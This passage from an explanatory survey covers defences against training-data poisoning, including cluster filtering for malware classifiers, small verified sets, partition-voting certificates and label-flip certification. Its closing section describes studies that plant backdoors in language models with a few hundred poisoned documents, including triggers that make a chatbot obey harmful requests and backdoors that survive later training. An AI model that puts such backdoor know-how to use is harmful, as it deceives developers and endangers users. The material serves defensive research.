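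On network traffic, discarding the last fifth of the clusters cut attack success rates from 51 to 88 per cent down to between 0 and 6.5 per cent. Patching worked better on network traffic than on malware, keeping success rates at or below 11 per cent. The more selective method preserved accuracy better on network traffic but let more attacks succeed, so neither way of choosing suspect data was best for both network traffic and malware.

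Removing the poison also removes clean data. In one network experiment, only one of the 20 clusters with the highest loss contained poison. There were about 700 clusters, so keeping 80 per cent of them means discarding about 140. Suppose the largest cluster holds half of 30,000 harmless files and the rest are spread evenly across the other clusters. Discarding the last fifth of the clusters then removes about 3,000 files. If 300 of those are poisoned, the defender loses nine clean files for every poisoned one.

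The discarded files are the harmless programs least like the rest, such as specialist tools with few users, and a classifier that never trains on them is more likely to block them. In the malware tests, discarding clusters gave a false alarm rate of about 2.1 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for patching. On 100,000 harmless files, that is about 500 more false alarms. Security companies consider such errors especially serious because they interrupt customers' work and somebody has to investigate them.

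Severi and colleagues offer no guarantee. They point out, but did not test, that an attacker could adapt by using a pattern that includes some unimportant features as well as important ones. This would probably make the backdoor weaker, but the poisoned files might no longer cluster together.

The defence also assumes that the attacker wants malware to get through, so it searches only the files labelled harmless. An attacker like the merchant, who wants a rival's product blocked, would instead poison the files labelled malicious, all of which step 3 accepts as unpoisoned.

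## Mislabelled and poisoned image collections: using a small verified set

Developers of image classifiers often gather pictures from the web and take the labels from captions or nearby text. They can't check millions of pictures by hand, but they can check a few dozen or a few thousand. A *verified set* is a small group of examples that someone has checked for correctness. The malware reviewers in the last section mainly corrected the labels of the files they looked at. A verified set is much more useful if the defender can also use it to draw conclusions about the unchecked examples.

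### Choosing from a short list

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what a learner can do when most of the data is corrupt. They write α for the share of genuine examples, so α = 1 − ε, and they assume nothing about the rest. If α is one half or less, the data alone may not determine the answer. Suppose 1,000 temperature readings include 300 genuine ones near 20 degrees, and an attacker has added 300 near 50 and 400 near 80. A learner can't tell from the readings alone which group is genuine.

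The learner can still narrow the answer down to 20, 50 or 80. A false group has to be about as large as the genuine one to be mistaken for it, so the data can contain only about 1/α such groups. In *list-decodable* learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. In *semi-verified* learning, the defender uses a few checked examples to pick from the list. Here, one checked reading of 21 degrees is enough to pick 20. The number of checks needed to choose among m answers grows only with log m, so going from 10 candidates to 100 roughly doubles the number of checks.

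For estimating an average, the result is as follows. Suppose each example has d features and the genuine examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Given at least d/α examples, the learner can, with high probability, produce a list of about 1/α averages, at least one of which is within a distance proportional to

σ · √(log(2/α) / α)

of the true average. If at least 51 per cent of the data is genuine, one answer is enough. The attacker may look at the genuine examples before choosing the false ones. But the genuine examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and the verified examples must come from the same distribution.

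The distance can be large. With α = 0.1, the formula gives about 5.5σ, before an unknown constant factor. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proves that a longer list can contain a much more accurate answer. For bell-shaped data with a variance of 1 in every direction, its method needs about log²(1/α)/r⁴ verified examples to get within a distance r of the true average, while using verified examples alone would take about d/r², where d is the number of features. With α = 0.25 and r = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, that is 19,200 examples against 100d, so the untrusted data reduces the number of verified examples needed once there are more than about 190 features. However, the proof also requires a number of untrusted examples that grows exponentially with the length of the list, and the list in this case would have about e¹⁹² entries. The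 method therefore works in principle but is far from practical.

The guarantee is also much weaker for classifiers than for averages. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, Charikar and colleagues derive a limit on the extra loss that is proportional to 1/√α, which is never below 1. A classifier that ignores the features has a loss of only log 2, or about 0.69. They call the limit "essentially vacuous". The theory explains why a few checks can help so much, but a defender with mislabelled pictures needs another method.

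### Measuring how labels go wrong

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use checked images to estimate how often an image of one class gets the label of another. Their method, gold loss correction, has four steps:

1. Train a network on the unchecked images. It learns to predict the label each image would get, mistakes included.
2. Run this network on the checked images. For each true class i, average the probability that it gives to label j:

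   Ĉᵢⱼ = (1/nᵢ) · Σ p̂(label j | x)

   where the sum runs over the nᵢ checked images of class i.
3. Train a second network g to predict the true class. On unchecked images, convert its answer into a prediction of the label before computing the loss:

   probability of label j = Σᵢ g(i | x) · Ĉᵢⱼ

4. On checked images, compare g's answer with the true class directly.

Suppose a web collection labels 60 per cent of its cats "dog" and 10 per cent of its dogs "cat":

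| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An ordinary network would learn to classify cats as dogs, since most cats are labelled "dog". With the correction, a network that assigns probability 1 to "cat" for a picture of a cat predicts the label "cat" with probability 0.4, which matches the data better than the 0.1 it would predict if it assigned probability 1 to "dog". Training therefore leads it to the right answer even though most of the cats' labels are wrong. The method fails only if the two rows are the same, because the labels then contain no information about the animal.

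Step 2 averages the network's probabilities instead of counting its top answers. The top answer for nearly every cat would be "dog", so counting would make it look as if all the cats were mislabelled, when only 60 per cent were.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method by changing a share of each class's labels to a single other class. They tried eleven shares, from none of the labels to all of them. The table gives roughly the average error over those shares when 5 per cent of the training examples were checked.

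| Data | Train on checked examples only | Train on everything, no correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 37.6% | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 82.4% | 62.1% | 27.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 36.9% | 49.2% | 25.2% |

The unchecked labels clearly helped, although on average half of them were wrong. But checking 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 still means checking 2,500 pictures, and the gain was smaller when fewer labels were checked or the mistakes were less regular. When the labels came from a classifier that was right 40 per cent of the time, checking 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 lowered the error only from 28.3 to 26.9 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, with 1 per cent checked and wrong labels spread evenly over the classes, the correction raised the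 average error from 25.5 to 28.1 per cent.

The correction also assumes that mistakes depend on the class and not on the particular picture, an assumption an attacker can easily break. Suppose an attacker takes 25 of 5,000 truck pictures, adds a small yellow square to each and labels them "bird". Only 0.5 per cent of the trucks are now labelled "bird", which looks like ordinary carelessness, but the mislabelled pictures include every truck with a yellow square. The correction allows for only one wrong label in 200, so the network can fit the labels on the marked trucks only by learning that a yellow square means "bird". Even a perfect estimate of the class averages would not prevent this backdoor. The correction also cannot help against clean-label poisoning, because the labels are already correct.

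### One bad picture in the verified set

Many defences against backdoors compare suspect data with verified clean data, or retrain a poisoned network on clean examples. These defences typically assume a clean subset of about 5 per cent of the training data, according to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five such defences perform when a few poisoned or mislabelled examples get into the verified set.

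| Defence | Bad examples in the verified set | Measure | With a clean set | With the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD (finds poisoned networks) | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score, where 50 is guessing | 99.9 | 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 30 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 18.8% | 62.7% |
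| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 8 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net (gives less weight to wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

A single bad picture ruined the frequency detector. MW-Net was the most robust. Even with 20 wrong labels in its verified set, it did better than a network with no defence, which had an accuracy of 70 per cent.

To test whether careful inspection can find corrupted pictures, Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Each inspector looked at 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, including 100 that an attacker had altered or relabelled, and judged whether each was clean and matched its label. They caught about 92 per cent of the pictures with only a false label and 89 per cent of those with both a false label and an altered image, but missed more than 86 per cent of those with only an altered image.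 They also rejected about 9 per cent of the clean pictures.

At those rates, inspecting images for alterations hardly helps. If 100 of 1,000 pictures were poisoned, the inspectors would pass 86 of the poisoned pictures and about 818 clean ones, so the share of poison would fall from 10 to 9.5 per cent. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger ones, which Zeng and colleagues did not test.

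### Selection rules that do worse than chance

A defender who can't trust inspectors could use a program to select the examples that look cleanest. This should be easier than removing all the poison, since the defender needs only a small clean subset and can reject thousands of good pictures. Zeng and colleagues tried five existing rules, most of them adapted from outlier detection, against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. In 25 of the 60 combinations, the rule on average selected a higher share of bad pictures than a random choice would have. Each rule did worse than chance against at least two attacks.

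Some failures were extreme. One rule reconstructs what a trained network treats as a typical picture of a class and selects the real pictures closest to it. When a clean-label backdoor attack called Narcissus had poisoned 10 per cent of a class, every picture the rule selected from that class was poisoned, presumably because the network had learned the planted pattern as the strongest sign of the class.

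Another rule keeps the pictures that are hard for a network to learn in its first few rounds of training, because networks usually learn backdoors quickly. Mislabelled pictures are also hard to learn, so when the attacker had changed 20 per cent of all labels at random, about 90 per cent of the pictures this rule selected were mislabelled. The rule assumes a particular kind of attack and is harmful when that assumption is wrong.

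Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the same tendency as Severi and colleagues' defence for malware detectors: a network trained only on clean data usually has a high loss on poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues therefore look for the subset B of the data D that gives the greatest value of

Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over all examples z in D but not in B

where θ(B) is the network trained on B, and L is its loss. In the case of the trucks with yellow squares, a network trained only on genuine birds and ordinary trucks will classify the altered trucks as trucks, and its loss on their "bird" labels will be high. If B also contains altered trucks, the network learns the square and the loss on the remaining ones falls.

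A network trained only on poisoned data would also do badly on the clean data. B must therefore contain at least half of the examples, which rules out that solution if most of the data is clean. Charikar and colleagues faced the same difficulty when the genuine data was in a minority, so they returned a list of answers.

Nobody can train a network on every possible subset, so Meta-Sift searches for a good one:

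1. Train a network on all the data for one round.
2. Add a second, very small network that turns each example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Go through the data once more in batches. For each batch, adjust the small network so that examples with low weights have high losses, then train the main network on the weighted examples.
4. Repeat the process from different random starts to get several pairs of networks.
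5. Crop, rotate, flip and blur the pictures at random, let each pair assign weights to its own altered copy of the data, and average the weights.
6. Select the pictures with the highest average weights in each class.

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in each of the twelve attacks, and none of them was bad. It also found clean sets in three subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The frequency detector caught 88.5 per cent of the images poisoned by a simple backdoor when it used pictures that Meta-Sift had selected from the poisoned data. It caught 89.3 per cent with a truly clean set and 44.9 per cent with a random one.

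The selection becomes less reliable as the defender selects more images. From 39,209 road-sign images, Meta-Sift could find about 4,000 clean ones when the attacker had changed labels, but against Narcissus its precision held only up to about 2,000. An attack that barely changed the data's distribution would also undermine the method. Other work, including *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), goes further and trains the final classifier only on the data it separates out as clean.

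### Comparing each picture with verified ones

A defender who has a clean set still has to find the poisoned pictures in the rest of the collection. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with 30 pictures of each class that have been verified as clean. They use a network trained on the whole collection to turn each picture into a list of features. For each training picture, they find the mixture of verified pictures of the same class whose features are closest to its own, then subtract that mixture.

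Suppose two verified pictures have the features (0, 2) and (4, 2). A training picture at (1, 2) is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second, so subtracting that mixture leaves nothing. Subtracting the same mixture from a picture at (1, 5) leaves 3 on the second feature. That picture may be poisoned, or it may be an unusual picture that the verified ones don't cover. Yang and colleagues therefore look for classes in which many pictures leave a remainder in the same direction, which a planted pattern would cause.

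In tests with twelve attacks and three image collections, SCR caught more than 99.5 per cent of the poisoned pictures on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the clean ones. But at 30 verified pictures per class, it needs 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. SCR also assumes that the attacker targets a single class, because it looks for classes that differ from the others. An attacker who planted patterns in most classes could make the poisoned classes look normal.

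In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of verified pictures needed by including some that an expert has confirmed to be poisoned. They reason that an inspection careful enough to confirm clean pictures will also find some poisoned ones, which other defences discard. For CIFAR-10, they use two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones, 22 in total. An earlier defence, De-Pois, assumed 10,000 verified pictures for the same collection.

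Training a classifier on 22 pictures would simply memorise them. Han and colleagues instead train a network on a different collection, CIFAR-100, to give pictures of the same class similar features. They then freeze it and give each unchecked picture x the score

g(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ · exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ))

where the sums run over the verified pictures, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one. The similarity sim is at most 1, and τ determines how strongly the closest pictures dominate. The defender discards x if its score is at least 0.5.

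For example, suppose the attacker has poisoned some dog pictures, and τ is 13. An unchecked picture has a similarity of 0.8 to the two verified poisoned dogs, 0.6 to the two verified clean dogs and 0.1 to the other 18 pictures. Its score is 0.93, so the defender discards it. A clean dog picture with similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 to the same three groups scores 0.21, so the defender keeps it.

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks that make the classifier misclassify one chosen picture. They ran each attack 20 times at each of three strengths, poisoning 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures each time.

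| Attack | Success without a defence | Success with SAGE | Poisoned pictures removed, of 500 | All pictures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 | 769–995 |
| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 | 832–858 |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 | 827–897 |

Up to half of the discarded pictures were clean, but these clean pictures made up at most about 1 per cent of the collection. EPIC, a defence that uses no verified set, held the success rate of gradient matching to between 5 and 10 per cent by discarding about 40 per cent of the training data. The discarded data included fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned pictures. With only 20 repetitions, one successful attack is 5 per cent, so small differences in success rate between defences mean little. The defences differ much more clearly in how much data they discarded.

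SAGE did less well against backdoors. It cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91 to 13 per cent, but the rates for three variants of another attack, Wicked Oddities, fell only from about 90 per cent or more to between 27 and 46 per cent. A rival defence, FLARE, stopped more of these attacks but left a classifier that was right only about half the time. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned pictures, and the attack's success rate fell from 30 to 10 per cent, or from six cases in 20 to two.

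### How many checks it takes to find poison

SAGE's count of 22 pictures excludes those an expert must inspect to find two poisoned ones. If 1 per cent of the data were poisoned, a perfect inspector checking pictures at random would need about 200 checks on average. An inspector who recognised 14 per cent of the poisoned pictures, like those in Zeng and colleagues' study, would need about 1,430 checks and would wrongly reject about 130 clean pictures. The defender would then have about 132 pictures marked as poisoned, only two of them correctly. Han and colleagues assume a much more thorough forensic examination, but they do not measure its accuracy or price.

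Finding rare poison is much harder. If the attacker controls a share ε of a large collection, the chance that m random checks include at least one poisoned example is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

The first section mentioned a study in which 250 tampered documents were enough for a backdoor in a language model, whatever the size of the training set. If an attack on a classifier also needed a fixed number of examples, random checks would become less useful as the collection grew:

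| Examples in the collection | ε with 250 poisoned | Chance that 1,000 checks include any | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 250,000 | 0.1% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 22% | About 12,000 |

These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every poisoned example. If the inspector recognises only 14 per cent of them, the chance of finding any in 1,000 checks falls to 13 per cent at ε = 0.1 per cent and about 3 per cent at ε = 0.025 per cent.

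A clean audit of 1,000 pictures would be weak evidence that nobody had attacked. A defender who checks that many without error and finds nothing can be 95 per cent confident only that ε is below about 0.3 per cent, which still allows 150 poisoned pictures in a collection of 50,000. Zeng and colleagues cite a clean-label backdoor that worked on Tiny ImageNet with 0.05 per cent poison, or about 50 pictures. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million web images, by buying expired web domains.

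A defender who only wants clean examples has an easier task. By the same formula, at ε = 0.1 per cent, 20 pictures chosen at random have a 98 per cent chance of all being clean, even if nobody inspects them. For 1,000 pictures, the chance is only 37 per cent. Small verified sets are therefore easier to keep clean, as well as cheaper. But when poison is this rare, it is also hard to find the confirmed poisoned examples that SAGE needs.

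### Whether the checked pictures are clean and typical

SAGE still relies on its 20 clean pictures being clean, and Han and colleagues did not test what happens if they are not. In their targeted attacks, all 500 poisoned pictures were in one class of 5,000, or 10 per cent of that class. If Zeng and colleagues' inspectors had chosen the two clean pictures for that class, the chance that at least one was poisoned would have been about 18 per cent. The defence can still work after one such mistake, at least when the poisoned pictures are as similar to one another as in the example with dogs. There, the mistake lowers a poisoned picture's score from 0.93 to 0.65, and the defender still discards it. If both supposedly clean dogs were poisoned, the score would fall just below 0.5 and the defender would keep the poison.

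The choice of clean pictures mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues picked them without balancing the classes, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200, and needed about five poisoned examples instead of two. Balance matters in the formula because, if the verified set contains two poisoned dogs and no clean ones, an ordinary dog resembles the poisoned dogs more than anything else in the set. With the similarities used above, its score rises from 0.21 to 0.98.

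Loss correction has a similar weakness. Suppose half the pictures in a collection are sharp, with 2 per cent of their labels wrong, and half are blurred, with 30 per cent wrong. The error rate for the whole collection is 16 per cent. If the experts verify only sharp pictures because the blurred ones take too long, the method will estimate about 2 per cent and leave most of the errors uncorrected. Charikar and colleagues' theory excludes this case by requiring the verified examples to come from the same distribution as the genuine data.

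The verified poisoned examples also have to be typical, and an attacker has some control over that. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned pictures less alike, though this would make each one less effective. Two examples of one attack may also be no help against a second attacker who uses another method. A defender can produce poisoned examples instead of searching for them. Gupta and Passerone (2026) did this with three known attacks in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, training detectors on 10 to 50 per cent of their data and using 176,200 images in their evaluation. This removes the shortage of poisoned examples, but the defender has to guess which attacks to imitate.

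## Poisoned image training sets: voting among separately trained models

Most of the defences against poisoning so far try to find the bad examples, and an attacker who knows the detection test can often design examples that pass it. A defender can instead limit how much any one example can affect the classifier's answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote. The defender doesn't need a verified dataset or have to guess what the attacker wants.

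### Why one example can change only one vote

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a number of parts, k.
2. Calculate a number from each training example by a fixed rule, called a hash function. The remainder after dividing that number by k decides which part the example joins.
3. Train one model on each part.
4. To classify a new picture, collect every model's answer and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

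For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and divide by the number of parts, and the remainder determines which part the image goes into. With 250 parts, an image whose pixel values add up to 1,000,003 goes into part 3.

The hash must depend only on the picture itself. If the defender assigned pictures to parts in rotation as they arrived, one extra picture would push every later picture into a different part and could change all the models. The same part must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the pictures within each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

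Now let an attacker add or remove r examples. Each of them belongs to one part, so at most r parts change. A model whose part hasn't changed gives the same answer as before, so at most r votes change. The winning class can lose at most r votes and any other class can gain at most r, which means that the winner's lead shrinks by at most 2r. The vote therefore tolerates at least

ρ = ⌊ (n_c − max [n_c′ + t]) / 2 ⌋

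changes, where n_c is the number of votes for the winner c, and the maximum runs over every other class c′. The term t is 1 if a tie would go to c′ and 0 if it would go to c. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

If 170 of 250 models vote "truck", 60 vote "bird" and ties go to "bird", then ρ is (170 − 61)/2 rounded down, or 54. After 54 changes, the worst possible result is 116 to 114, and "truck" still wins. A 55th change could make it 115 each, and "bird" would win the tie.

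The proof does not depend on the attacker's aim. It also holds if the clean and poisoned data are swapped, so the defender can calculate ρ from models trained on data that may already be poisoned. If that data is at most 54 changes away from the clean data, training on the clean data would have given the same answer. Unlike the limit for outlier tests, this certificate applies to each prediction separately.

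The certificate guarantees only that poisoning didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so a certificate for 54 changes covers only 27 altered pictures. The defender also needs some reason to believe the attacker made no more than 54 changes.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the vote also covers backdoors, because the defender can count the votes for a picture that carries the attacker's pattern. This assumes that the pattern would not fool models trained on clean data. If it would, the attack is evasion, which the vote does not prevent.

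### What small parts cost

Levine and Feizi count a test picture as certified against r changes if the vote classifies it correctly and ρ is at least r. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which half of the test pictures still meet both conditions.

| Collection | Parts | Pictures per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test pictures |
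|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

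When the digit training set is split into 3,000 parts, each model sees about two examples of each digit and is right only half the time. The correct digit can still get the most votes because the wrong votes are spread over the nine other digits.

Splitting the training set into more parts allows a larger certificate, since ρ cannot exceed half the number of models, but it leaves each model with less training data. The gain outweighed the loss on digits, but not on photographs or road signs. With 1,000 parts, the vote classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly even without an attack. The lead of 110 votes in the example above is therefore larger than one should expect for photographs. With 250 models, half of the CIFAR-10 pictures could not be certified against even six changes.

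The guarantee covers only nine changes in 50,000 pictures, or 0.018 per cent, and it reduces accuracy to 70 per cent, when a single network trained on the whole collection can exceed 90. A real attack might need many more than nine pictures, because the proof assumes that a single bad example is always enough to change a model's vote. It also assumes that the attacker can use all nine changes against each test picture separately.

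### Getting more from the same data

Researchers have since changed how they divide the data and count the votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example to train several models. One poisoned example then affects several votes, but the attacker can't pick those votes individually, and some of them may already have been against the winning class.

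*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round between the two leading classes, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it considers more likely. In the example with 250 models, 20 votes went to other classes. If all 20 of those models prefer "truck" to "bird", the lead grows from 110 to 130 votes. The certificate must also rule out two less direct attacks: eliminating "truck" in the first round, or getting a third class into the second round that beats "truck" there. Even so, the method certified more predictions than either of the earlier ones.

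Better ways of counting the votes may not let defenders tolerate much more poison. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify accurately, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the defender uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. The way to tolerate more poison would then be to find models that learn from less data.

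Some models lose much of their accuracy when each trains on only a small share of the data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (late 2026) examines this problem in graph networks, which classify items partly by the links between them. Dividing the labels of one collection into 100 parts cut the vote's accuracy to just over 20 per cent. Training that let the models supply some of the missing labels generally raised it to between 70 and 80 per cent. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the researchers could use only about ten parts, and almost no predictions were certifiably safe against even one change.

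Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question whether the defender should spread poison evenly. For example, ten models might each fail if trained on three or more poisoned examples. A hash that spreads 30 poisoned examples evenly then gives every model three, and the whole vote fails. If the defender can instead concentrate all 30 in two parts of the training data, the other eight models outvote the two bad ones.

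Bena and colleagues score each training example on several indicators of poisoning and use the combined risk to decide which part of the training set it joins. They discard no examples, so a false alarm doesn't remove a good one from training. In their experiments, their method was more robust than existing voting methods even with a moderate number of models, as long as the training set was already robust enough.

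The experiments covered flipped labels in two-class problems with tabular data, not images, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew the indicators could try to make poisoned examples look safe. The proof above also does not apply to this method, because an example's risk depends on the rest of the training set. One planted example can therefore change how others are assigned and affect more than one model.

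### When only the labels can be wrong

A defender can prove much more if the pictures are trustworthy and the attacker can change only their labels. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020), the defender flips each training label at random with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, and imagines repeating this many times. The final answer is the one that most of these classifiers would give.

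The random flips hide the attacker's. Take two sets of labels that differ in r places, one clean and one poisoned. After random flipping, each becomes a probability distribution over possible sets of labels, and the two distributions overlap heavily if r is small. A standard measure of how far apart they are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals

r · (1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q)

If a share p of the classifiers agree on the answer, the majority cannot change while this divergence is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). Solving for r gives the certificate for two classes:

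r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q)]

With 99 per cent agreement, the answer is safe against 19 flipped labels when q = 0.4, but not against even one when q = 0.1. Stronger noise gives a larger certificate for the same agreement, but makes agreement harder to reach because the classifiers have less to learn from.

Training thousands of networks on scrambled labels would take too long. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use linear classifiers, for which they can calculate a bound on p without sampling. A separate network, trained without these labels, first turns each picture into features. On pictures of dogs and fish, the method kept a certified accuracy of 81.3 per cent against an attacker who could have reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1 per cent. On handwritten ones and sevens, its accuracy without an attack was 94.5 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent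 for an undefended classifier.

Levine and Feizi adapted their vote to the same problem and got larger certificates. Since the pictures are trustworthy, every model can use features learned from all of them, and only the labels need to be split into separate parts. With 1,000 parts, this change raised the vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.5 to 89.0 per cent. Half of the test pictures were safe against 392 flipped labels, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' method.

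An extreme case shows how much of this depends on trusting the images. Levine and Feizi sorted images of ones and sevens into two clusters without using the labels, then took a majority vote of the labels to decide which cluster was which. The classifier was 95.5 per cent accurate, and would have remained so with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (45.8 per cent) flipped. The clustering had already separated the digits by shape, so the labels were needed only to name the clusters. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can also change the images and so attack the clustering itself.

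The guarantees for all these votes still assume that one flipped label can change a model's vote, which is very pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's vote. Suppose ten models vote eight to two between two classes, and a tie would go to the other class. By the usual count, the vote tolerates two flips. If changing any one model's vote takes 15 flips, the attacker has to change three models' votes, which takes 45 flips, so the vote tolerates 44.

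At the median, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5 per cent more flips on CIFAR-10 than 1,000 models certified in the usual way. A defender may therefore not need thousands of tiny parts. But the exact calculation applies only to infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model that mathematicians can analyse. For networks of ordinary size, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use a looser method.

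Defenders can also train classifiers to withstand flipped labels without a certificate. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) repeatedly flip the labels of some of the examples that most influence the classifier's dividing line, and adjust the classifier to cope. They chose not to flip the labels that cause the greatest loss, because those examples tend to be far from the line and easy to spot. Their classifiers stayed more accurate than the alternatives as attackers flipped more labels, but they showed this only for the attacks they tried.

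### Counting poison by number or by share

These certificates are stated as a number of poisoned examples, while most earlier defences used the poisoned share, ε. The difference matters most for large collections. An attack that needs to poison 0.1 per cent of the data takes 50 pictures in a collection of 50,000 and 5,000 in a collection of 5 million, but an attack that needs a fixed number of pictures gets no harder as the collection grows.

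The best evidence for a fixed number comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the study of 250 poisoned documents mentioned in the first section. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 6 and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger models generally got more text, as they do in practice. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

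The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model with its standard amount of text and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. This more than twentyfold difference had almost no effect on the result.

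In smaller experiments, they trained a model to switch from English to German and varied the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned (trained further) a chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

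Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and their largest model was small compared with commercial chatbots. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive later training to make the model helpful and safe.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested three models and found that a backdoor planted early in training could survive a full series of clean later stages. It worked more often in larger models, and the largest still sometimes responded to it when only 0.0005 per cent of the early training data was poisoned. Because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of poisoned data from the effect of its share. But 0.0005 per cent of 100 billion is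 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 or so in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on one model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when 750 would have been 49 per cent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports measuring poisoning by number rather than share, but it also shows that 250 examples is not a universal threshold. The number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn and at which stage of training.

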